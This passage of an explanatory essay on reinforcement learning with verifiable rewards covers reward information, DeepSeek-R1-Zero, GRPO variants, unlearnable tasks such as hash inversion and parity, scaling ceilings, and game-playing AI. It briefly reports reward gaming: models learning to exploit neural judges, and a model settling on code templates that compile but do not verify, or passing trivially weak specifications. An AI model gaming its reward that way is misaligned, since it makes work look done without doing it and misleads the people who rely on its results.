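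H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Most information per attempt | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.8% |

At a pass rate of 0.1 per cent, a success gives about 10 bits of information, but a model needs about 693 attempts to have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The table is symmetrical, so an attempt gives as little information on average at a pass rate of 99.9 per cent as at 0.1 per cent.

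Problems that give no signal are common in real collections. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with records of how often a small Llama model solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight attempts, 44 per cent of the problems would give no signal. With groups of 64, 17 per cent still would. In the recorded attempts, the model solved 7.2 per cent of the problems every time and never solved 4.0 per cent.

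Ordinary training on text provides far more information than a pass-or-fail reward. At every position, training compares the model's prediction with the actual token. If the model gave that token a probability of one in four, the token conveys 2 bits. At an average of 2 bits per token, a 10,000-token document conveys 20,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward for a 10,000-token attempt conveys at most 1 bit.

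Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the move from predicting text to reinforcement learning cut the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also argues that RL training brings poor returns. Using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that RL training needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing when it answers. Companies could afford such increases at first because they had spent so little on RL, but he expects further increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on RL scaling, and that the cost of reaching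 a given level of capability falls quickly.

The lack of information per attempt doesn't by itself explain Ord's second estimate. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computing as text prediction for the same gain, each further tenfold increase in computing would still help as much as before. Returns diminish faster only if the disadvantage grows during training, which could happen if the model almost never solves the remaining problems.

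Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has also argued that a model learns much less per sample from RL than from training on examples. But he suggests in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this "may be a good thing", because RL changes the model only as much as is needed to get a better outcome. A model that learns to predict every token of an algebra textbook also learns the author's favourite phrases and the names of the people in the word problems. A pass-or-fail result contains only one bit, which is whether the solution worked, and the update is less likely to overwrite other things the model knows.

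This is a good reply to the claim that RL must be weak because it receives so few bits. It doesn't help with the problems in the bottom row of the table, where a model gets almost no information of any kind.

Patel also describes on-policy self-distillation, which gives a denser signal. A model that has worked on a project for a long time has notes, errors and corrections in its context. Training moves a copy without that context towards the original model's predictions at each token. This doesn't need a verifier, but it only works if the context led the original model to the right conclusions.

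### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, was the first large use of RLVR that a company documented openly. OpenAI had released a comparable model, o1, several months earlier without publishing its training method.

DeepSeek started from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. It skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts, which comes to about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens, then doubled the limit after step 8,200.

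Two simple rules set the reward, with equal weight:

- Accuracy: for mathematics, a program compared the final answer with an answer key. For programming problems, it ran the code on prepared tests.
- Format: the model had to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics questions because proofs are difficult to check. It also did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

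The team tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The average pass rate rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts, the score was 86.7 per cent. The paper's first version gave 71.0 per cent instead of 77.9, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats the earlier figure.

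The model's answers also grew much longer during training. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The rules did not directly reward length or checking. The likely explanation is that attempts with more checking were right more often, so rewarding correct answers alone made checking more common.

Each accuracy result carried at most 1 bit of information, so all 5.3 million carried at most 670 kilobytes, about as much as the plain text of one novel. A model can't learn mathematics from scratch with that little information, so most of what R1-Zero needed must already have been in the base model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also conclude in the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that base models have great untapped potential for complex reasoning.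 Researchers disagree about whether RL adds abilities beyond those of the base model.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, so DeepSeek built a successor, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages. It first had the base model imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used RL with an extra reward for keeping to one language. After another round of imitation, which included writing and other general tasks, a second round of RL combined the rule-based rewards with neural networks that scored helpfulness and safety.

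| Benchmark | What it tests | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming, percentile among human entrants | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| IF-Eval | Following precise instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Preferred answers to general requests | 24.7% | 87.6% |

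The extra stages raised scores most on the last two benchmarks, which test skills that R1-Zero's rewards barely covered. R1-Zero's low scores on those benchmarks don't show that RL damaged it, because it had never been trained to follow instructions. On AIME, the extra stages added only about two points.

Other models have since overtaken R1 too, but its training method, GRPO, is still in use. Bay and Yearick call it the workhorse of current training with verifiable rewards. Researchers have developed variants such as Dr. GRPO and DAPO. DAPO deals with the groups from which the model learns nothing.

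### Keeping tasks in the useful range

Tian, Li and colleagues note in *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) that trainers routinely discard tasks that a model always or never solves. Checking pass rates only before training isn't enough, because a task that was useful at the start becomes too easy as the model improves. DAPO therefore filters during training, dropping every task whose attempts all pass or all fail and sampling more until the batch is full of tasks with mixed results. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this method trained the model fastest per update but needed 3.5 times as many attempts.

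Tan's thesis illustrates what happens when suitable tasks are scarce. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task contains a formal specification of what a program should do, and the verifier accepts the model's program only if it can prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. In a first run, a 7-billion-parameter model's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But some specifications were so weak that a trivial program satisfied them, and others revealed the solution.

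Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to find unfaithful, leaky or trivial specifications in a larger collection of 2,334 tasks. Removing those tasks left 1,149, with 919 for training and 230 for testing. Before training on this harder set, the model's average reward on the test tasks was 0.003. A single verified program among the 230 would have produced a higher average, so the model probably started with a few programs that compiled and none that verified. Its average reward rose to 0.247 after 120 steps, then fell to 0.097 by step 150.

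Only some of the 919 tasks were much use for training because, as Tan explains, GRPO learns mainly from tasks that the model solves only part of the time. By comparison, the original DAPO experiments used 17,000 mathematics problems. Better specifications made each reward more trustworthy but successes rarer, so the model had less to learn from.

Partial credit can provide a training signal before any program succeeds. In these runs, a program that verified earned 1, one that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. Suppose that three of eight programs compile and none verifies. The mean reward is 0.0375 and the standard deviation is 0.048, so the three that compile get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. The advantages would be the same if compiling earned the full reward of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of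 the reward.

If one of the other five programs does verify, its advantage is +2.62, and the advantage of the three that only compile drops to −0.20. Partial credit therefore guides the model towards working code until an attempt verifies, and training then favours programs that verify over those that only compile. If no attempt ever verifies, GRPO keeps pushing the model to write programs that compile, however small the credit for it. Tan saw the model settle on templates that compiled but did not verify.

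In a later run, the model could try each task up to four times and see the verifier's error messages between tries. The reward for success was 1 on the first try and 25 per cent less on each later try. The model learned the easier requirements first. On held-out tasks, the share of tries with badly formatted output fell from about 70 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent. The share that compiled rose from 5 to 67 per cent, but the share that passed verification only reached about 10 per cent.

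After training, the model solved 31.1 per cent of the held-out tasks within four tries, up from 5.4 per cent. This run also used different rewards and a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much the error messages helped. They may not have helped much with repairs, since 87 of a sample of 90 successes on held-out tasks came on the first try.

Error messages are one kind of hint, which is information that makes a task easier during practice. Tian and colleagues measured how much a hint can matter, although they didn't train a model on the results. Their 15 tasks, some taken or adapted from the SkillsBench benchmark, depended on private conventions, such as using 235 rather than 240 as the denominator in a calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 failed all the tasks without a short file explaining the conventions, but passed 68 per cent of its attempts with the file. At that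 pass rate, about 95 per cent of groups of eight attempts would include both passes and failures.

The model could not have worked out by reasoning that it should use 235, so without the file it would have had to guess. For other tasks, a hint might be the first lines of a proof, which the trainer would have to withdraw gradually so that the model learns to find them itself.

A curriculum changes the tasks instead. Tan proposed, but did not test, starting with tasks that the base model sometimes solves and moving to harder ones as its pass rate rises. A sudoku generator can do this easily by printing fewer clues as the model improves. Building a curriculum for an unsolved mathematical conjecture is much harder, because mathematicians may not know which easier problems would prepare a model to prove it.

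## Why unlimited data does not guarantee a solution

The argument's third premise is that learning continues until the system solves the task. But training can stall even if the verifier never makes a mistake, because the model may never produce a success to learn from, or practice on one problem may not help with the next.

### Finding the first success

Suppose a task takes 20 consecutive choices, each with one right and one wrong option, and a model guesses each one. It gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts (2^20 is 1,048,576). A computer can often make that many attempts, but every further choice halves the chance of success.

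| Consecutive choices | Pass rate if each choice is right 50% of the time | Pass rate if each choice is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 35% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 12% |
| 50 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 38,000 |

The last column suggests why RL on language models starts from a base model. Learning to imitate human text makes most of the model's individual choices good enough that some attempts succeed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that language models can't yet learn to reason from experience alone. A model with random parameters could write so many different things that it would almost never earn a reward.

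If a model has pass rate p and makes k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k ≈ 1 − e^(−pk)

where the approximation holds for small p. With k = 1/p attempts the chance is 63 per cent, and with three times as many it is 95 per cent. This seems to support the premise, since the chance approaches 1 for any p above zero, and a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability.

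But p can be so small that success is unlikely at any practical k. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run used about 5.3 million attempts. If DeepSeek had used them all on one task that required 20 correct choices, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right, the chance of at least one success would have been over 99 per cent. With 50 such choices, it would have been about 1 in 200 million. GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, so without a success, the model's chance of solving the task would not have improved during training.

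If the verifier checked each choice as the model made it, the model would need two tries per choice on average, so 20 choices would take about 40 tries instead of a million. But the verifier would then have to recognise promising unfinished attempts, which is often much harder than recognising a finished solution. Lean, for example, confirms that a proof step is logically valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof.

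### A checkable task that nobody knows how to learn

SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any text or file into a 256-bit fingerprint. Software uses it to detect altered files. In hexadecimal, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Any small change to the input flips about half of the bits, with no pattern that anyone has managed to exploit.

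The reverse task is to find an input that produces a given fingerprint. A computer can check a proposed input in around a millionth of a second. It can also generate endless practice problems, each with a known solution, by choosing random inputs and hashing them, just as it can generate quadratic equations from their solutions.

Yet nobody has published a method, learned or otherwise, that does usefully better than guessing. If the original input was 256 random bits, guessing would take about 10^77 attempts. A machine making a trillion trillion guesses a second would need about 4 × 10^45 years.

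This task nominally has all five properties in Wei's verifier's law. Everyone agrees on what counts as a solution, and checking is fast, parallel and free of noise. A program can even rank wrong answers by how many of the 256 bits match, which provides a continuous reward. But the ranking doesn't help find the right input, because an input that matches 200 bits is no more similar to it than one that matches 120.

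In Wei's hexagon problem, by contrast, moving one hexagon slightly in a good packing usually gives another packing of similar quality, so a search can improve its answer a little at a time. Wei's list requires that solutions be easy to rank, but it seems to be missing a sixth property, which is that good solutions resemble better ones.

The hash task also clarifies a result in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The paper defines a task's reliability ceiling as

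R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone has seen the input X, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, the paper sets R* at 1, meaning the input contains enough information for a perfect score. The hash task also has an R* of about 1 if the secret is 128 random bits, because its fingerprint almost certainly identifies it uniquely. Yet nobody can recover the secret from the fingerprint. A ceiling of 1 therefore does not show how much computation a solution takes.

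Nobody has proved that reversing SHA-256 is hard. Cryptographers have broken the older functions MD5 and SHA-1 by finding two inputs with the same fingerprint, which is easier than reversing them. A person or an AI system may someday find a weakness in SHA-256, but so far a perfect verifier and endless examples have not been enough to reverse it.

### Parity: an easy solution that training misses

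Parity functions have a fast solution, but the usual way of training neural networks doesn't find it. The input is a string of d bits, and someone has secretly chosen some of the positions. The answer is 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, the answer for 10110 is 1, because they contain three 1s. Changing any one of those three bits flips the answer, whatever the other two bits in the string are.

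*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) analyses this task, starting from the fact that two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. A learner that has identified 29 of 30 secret positions is therefore right 50 per cent of the time, the same as one that has identified none.

This leaves the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network, with almost nothing to go on. Write the right answer for input x as h(x), which is +1 or −1, and let g(x) be how much the network's output on x changes when one parameter changes. With squared error as the training loss, the secret affects the gradient for that parameter only through the average of h(x)g(x) over all inputs. Since different parity functions are uncorrelated,

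sum over all 2^d secrets of (average of h·g)² ≤ average of g²

The total on the left has a fixed limit and is spread across 2^d possible secrets. For 30 bits there are about a billion secrets, so for a typical one the average of h·g is at most about 1/33,000 of the typical size of g. Estimating that average from n random examples gives an error of about 1/√n of the typical size of g. The network therefore needs around a billion examples before the average exceeds the error, and around 10^30 for 100 bits.

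The same calculation applies to a pass-or-fail reward, because on a question with two possible answers the reward reveals which one was right.

A standard algebra method needs only slightly more than d examples to find the secret. Each example gives one equation about which positions belong to the secret, and a computer can solve 100 such equations almost instantly. So an AI system that recognised the task and wrote a short program to solve it would succeed, even though a network trained directly on examples would fail. Parity therefore shows that more training on a task doesn't always lead to its solution, though AI may still solve the task in some other way.

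### P, NP and Hassabis's reply

Reversing a hash seems to be hard for every program, unlike parity, which is easy for the right program. Whether P equals NP is a question about this kind of difficulty. P equals NP if every problem that is quick to check (NP) is also quick to solve (P), where "quick" means in polynomial time. For an input of size n = 100, a polynomial-time method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while an exponential-time method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

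A fast method for solving sudoku on grids of any size would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. The same is true of thousands of other problems in NP, including many kinds of timetabling. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, some tasks are quick to check but have no method that is fast on every large case. Training can't get around this, because a trained network is itself a program that takes a certain number of steps.

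This limit applies only to methods that must work on every case as the problems grow. A computer can solve an ordinary nine-by-nine sudoku in a fraction of a second. A system can also be very useful if it solves most of the timetables that schools need, or finds a timetable that is nearly the best.

Hassabis relies on this gap between worst cases and real ones. In the interview with Manyika, he says he suspects that P is not equal to NP, but argues that the usual analysis leaves out work done in advance, such as training. Training uses a huge amount of computing once and compresses what it finds into a network, which can then quickly narrow down each new search. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and AlphaGo could play well because its network picked out the few moves worth exploring. Hassabis and Manyika discuss the idea that this might work widely in nature because most natural things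 have stable structures that evolved and survived over time, which should give a network patterns to learn.

Proteins suit Hassabis's argument particularly well. A real protein usually folds in seconds or less without trying 10^300 shapes, so some shortcut must exist. He also limits his claim, saying that with enough advance work, systems can "seemingly" answer "some" highly complex questions, and only "approximately optimally".

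Training in advance doesn't help where there is no pattern to learn. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to have none, so any amount of training would help only if they made a mistake. Theorists have also studied programs that receive a limited set of hints prepared beforehand for each input size, and most believe that even these programs can't solve all the hard problems in NP quickly. Training in advance explains why AI does so well on many checkable problems, but it doesn't extend that success to all of them.

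### What "possible to solve" means

The second sentence of Wei's law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so whether the hash task is a counterexample depends on what that phrase means.

If a task counts as "possible" whenever a solution exists, the law is a bold claim, and the hash task is a counterexample. The hash task is no longer a counterexample if "possible" means that an AI system could find the solution with a realistic amount of computing. But then the law amounts to little more than the claim that AI will solve the tasks it is able to solve, which is close to true by definition.

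Wei's forecast for the next few years has the same weakness, despite its deadline, because it covers only "solvable" problems. If a problem remained unsolved, he could say it was not solvable.

A version that evidence could refute needs a test of solvability that doesn't depend on whether AI succeeds. One might read:

- The task has Wei's five properties.
- Skilled people can do it within a day, or an existing model succeeds at least once in 10,000 attempts.
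- Within three years, a model trained on at most a billion attempts solves 95 per cent of new problems of the same type.

The numbers are arbitrary, but anyone can fix them in advance, and the claim would be refuted if models missed the target on a single qualifying task. The hash task doesn't qualify, because neither people nor models can do it. Most unsolved mathematical problems don't qualify either, so this version also loses much of what makes Wei's law exciting. To include them, a forecaster would have to name specific problems and dates.

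### Whether RLVR creates abilities

The second condition in that list includes an existing model's pass rate because researchers disagree about how RLVR affects performance on tasks that a base model almost never solves. Some think RLVR creates new abilities, while others think it makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions by giving both many attempts at each problem. They measured coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models had higher coverage when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. With 128 attempts at the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion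 parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version. In another run, training raised the first-attempt pass rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but coverage at 256 attempts fell.

Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 60 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass rate has risen from 1 to 30 per cent, but its coverage at 1,024 attempts has fallen from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

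Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers on the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved. On the AIME, it did so for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

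Their evidence that the base model could already produce every solution the trained model produces is weaker. They measured the probability that the base model assigns to the trained model's answers, but only on two AIME problems. They also acknowledge that, given astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. So the claim that a solution is "already in the base model" is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

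Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually beat the base model. The main reply, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), argued that earlier training runs had been too short. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, which took 16,000 hours of GPU time. *ProRL* reported solution strategies that the base model had not shown.

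Each result seems to hold for some tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, and especially in mathematics, the pass rate rose and coverage at 1,024 attempts fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base models rarely solved, a Qwen model's pass rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its coverage from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the change in its coverage on a programming benchmark.

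The length of training may explain part of this. Their 200 training steps gave each mathematics problem about 34 attempts on average. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, there is only a 3 per cent chance that any of the 34 succeeds. Training can't reinforce a solution that never turns up, and it may make that solution even rarer by reinforcing more common ones.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions before training and another 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to that question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which repeatedly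 halves the list it searches.

The base model may already use a strategy that doesn't appear in a sample of its answers. If it uses a strategy 5 per cent of the time, there is a 44 per cent chance that none of 16 answers will use it. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model that picks a strategy and then carries it out, that training can widen or narrow coverage just by changing how often the model picks each existing strategy.

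Chess lets researchers look more closely because a program can check every move. Shen and colleagues trained small models on human games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally with RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it reinforced correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but also some wrong moves. For the three largest of the four model sizes in their main comparison, RL barely changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts.

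For someone using the model, a move that goes from nearly absent to common is a new ability, even if the model always had a small chance of making it. But the third premise depends more on cases where that chance is too low for training to find the move at all. In those cases, the evidence suggests that the model needs outside help. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's worked solutions, raised coverage well above the base model's.

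A small amount of such help may be enough. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified the problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then trained it with ordinary GRPO. Across five models, average coverage at 256 attempts on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

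Simon, Eble and Radons (*Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, 2026) propose, but have not yet tested, a method that gives the model a finished solution and asks it to work out the underlying idea, which then becomes training material. Both methods need someone who can already solve the problem or a similar one, so they more clearly help a model match its teachers than surpass them.

### Measured learning curves

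Khatri and colleagues measured how far RLVR gets when developers keep adding computing. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. Its average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

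Suppose the pass rate starts at 21 per cent, the ceiling is 61 per cent, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. The pass rate is 41 per cent after 2,000 GPU-hours, 53 per cent after 4,000 and 58.6 per cent after 8,000. Doubling the compute to 16,000 GPU-hours adds less than two percentage points. No amount of further training would take the model past 61 per cent.

The ceiling and steepness in this example are close to those of the researchers' best method, ScaleRL, which had a fitted ceiling of 0.61. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. From three repeated runs, they estimated an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling.

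So for this model, method and set of problems, learning levels off before the task is solved, even though a program can check every answer. But the ceiling depends on the model and how it is trained, and is not a property of mathematics. In early experiments, the software that generated attempts and the software that trained the model rounded numbers slightly differently. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so 0.52 was not the limit of RLVR. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the smaller model's final performance using a sixth of the RL compute.

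The researchers also reused a fixed set of about 53,000 training problems, so the curve shows what happens with unlimited attempts at that set. Endless new problems might raise the ceiling if they taught new skills.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) divides training choices into those that can raise the ceiling, such as the data, the verifier and the model's architecture, and those that mainly change how fast a model approaches it. It puts numerical precision in the second group. In later experiments by Khatri and colleagues, precision hardly affected the ceiling of the complete ScaleRL method on the smaller model, but in their earlier experiments higher precision had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The division is useful, although which group a choice belongs in may depend on the rest of the method.

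Ceilings are also hard to measure. Shen and colleagues point out that the S-curve levels off only after very long training, so a shorter run can't reliably identify the ceiling, A. They instead used a straight line in which every tenfold increase in RL computing adds the same amount to the pass rate. This trend can't continue forever, since no pass rate exceeds 100 per cent. In their chess experiments, models that predicted human games better before RL also performed better after the same amount of RL, so part of what looks like a limit of RL comes from the earlier training.

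Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to their first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming levelled off like an S-curve. Predictions were fairly reliable for mathematics and worse for programming and planning.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied simulators instead of language tasks, training agents at Google DeepMind in the shooting game Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. A program generates the levels for both games, so agents never run out of new levels to practise on. The average score didn't grow smoothly enough to predict, so the researchers had pairs of agents play the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted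 the wins into Elo ratings.

In Craftax, each tenfold increase in computing added about 224 Elo points, enough for the better-trained agent to win on roughly 78 per cent of levels. Yet the largest agent scored only 54.0 per cent on the Craftax benchmark, which was a new record. Elo ratings can keep rising as each agent beats the last by a small margin, even if none comes close to completing the game.

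More training could raise that score, since the agent's training took only 10^19 arithmetic operations, less than Shen and colleagues spent on their largest chess model before RL began. But progress in Craftax was uneven, and over part of the range the best model size shrank as computing increased. Zheng and colleagues link this to ray interference, in which learning one part of a task holds back learning the others, so that progress stalls and restarts. They argue that scaling laws don't hold in every environment, so a developer can't count on a new simulator to produce steady progress just because an earlier one did.

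## Games that fell to learning systems, and what "solved" meant

Games are the best evidence that a system can keep learning from practice until it outplays everyone. Programs have beaten the best people at backgammon, Go, poker and Stratego, mostly after practising against copies of themselves. People often say that AI has "solved" these games, but the word has three meanings:

- Proved: a computer has worked out the result of perfect play from the starting position.
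- Superhuman: a program plays better than any person.
- Unexploitable: no opponent can gain an advantage over the program, even after studying it in advance.

A superhuman program can still have a weakness that an amateur could use.

### Checkers: a game with a proof

By 1996 Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, was much stronger than any human player. That didn't make it perfect or settle whether it was better than Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly beat the program in 1992 and had to abandon a rematch in 1994 because of illness. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and that the program can always get at least a draw.

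To build the proof, a computer worked backward from the end of the game, finding the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 39 trillion positions. It also searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached positions it had already solved.

The forward search could skip most positions because proving that Black can avoid losing requires only one good move for Black at each turn, although the computer must consider every reply by White. If each player always has eight possible moves, looking ten moves ahead involves about a billion positions (8^10). In the best case, this shortcut reduces them to about 33,000 (8^5). The proof examined very roughly 10^14 of the 5 × 10^20 possible positions, or one in five million.

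Game theorists call this a weak solution because it provides a strategy only from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result of every position that can arise. The checkers proof doesn't necessarily show how to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake, so a program that followed only the proof might let a beginner draw.

Chess and Go are far too large for this approach. When people call those games solved, they nearly always mean that programs are superhuman.

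### The record from backgammon to StarCraft

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its previous estimate of the winning chances towards its new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted its last estimate towards the actual result. The dice helped because they kept leading games into new positions. Tesauro also gave the program some measurements of the board that backgammon experts consider important.

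Deep Blue, which is often listed next to TD-Gammon, did not learn its play. People had tuned its scoring formula, as Sutton noted. Fortune (2016) reported Google executives' explanation that Go needed a different approach because it had too many possible moves for the brute-force calculation that had worked in chess. Deep Blue shows how far a perfect simulator can take a search program, but it isn't evidence that practice produces skill.

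| System and game | Source and amount of practice | Opponent and result |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, backgammon, early 1990s | 1.5 million self-play games | Lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games |
| Deep Blue, chess, 1997 | None; it searched about 200 million positions a second | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Libratus, two-player no-limit poker, 2017 | Self-play, using millions of processor-hours | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands |
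| Pluribus, six-player no-limit poker, 2019 | Self-play for eight days on one 64-core server | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2, 2019 | Self-play equal to about 45,000 years | Beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II, 2019 | About 971,000 human games, then tens of thousands of virtual years in a league | Ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players |
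| DeepNash, Stratego, 2022 | About 5 billion self-play games | Ranked third on the Gravon website |
| Ataraxos, Stratego, 2025 | 163 million self-play games | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against the most decorated player |

Some of these results came with restrictions. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight each other, and each player chooses a character, or hero, from more than a hundred. OpenAI Five's matches allowed only 17 heroes. The system also read the state of the game directly from the software instead of looking at a screen, and some of its routine decisions, such as which items to buy, followed human-written scripts. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games.

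DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating human games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Imitation alone made it better than about 84 per cent of players. For the ranked games, DeepMind limited how quickly it could act and made it move a camera around the map as people do. *Simulation Substitutes for Data*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives AlphaStar's ranking above 99.8 per cent of players as an example of what simulation can achieve. That ranking doesn't make AlphaStar superhuman, because the best players are in the other 0.2 per cent.

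### What made games easy to practise

Game designers had given all these games exact rules, instant restarts and an undisputed winner before AI researchers began working on them. These properties are close to what Karpathy and Wei require of a verifiable task.

Turning exact rules into a fast simulator still takes work. Stratego, for example, limits how long one piece can chase another, so the simulator has to remember earlier positions as well as the current one. The team behind Ataraxos wrote a simulator that runs on graphics processors and aimed for about 10 million board updates a second.

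AlphaZero also benefited from playing games with a fully visible board, a single opponent, and matches short enough that a win or loss was a useful signal about each move. Poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II each lack at least one of these features, so the developers of systems that play them needed extra methods.

### Hidden information

In chess, the best move depends only on the position. In poker, it also depends on what a player would have done with other cards. Suppose there is 100 dollars in the pot and a player bets another 100, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff. The opponent risks 100 dollars to win 200. If a share q of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

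200q − 100(1 − q)

which is zero when q is one third. A player who never bluffs will find that good opponents always fold, so the strong hands earn nothing extra. The value of betting with a strong hand therefore depends on how often the same player bets with a weak one.

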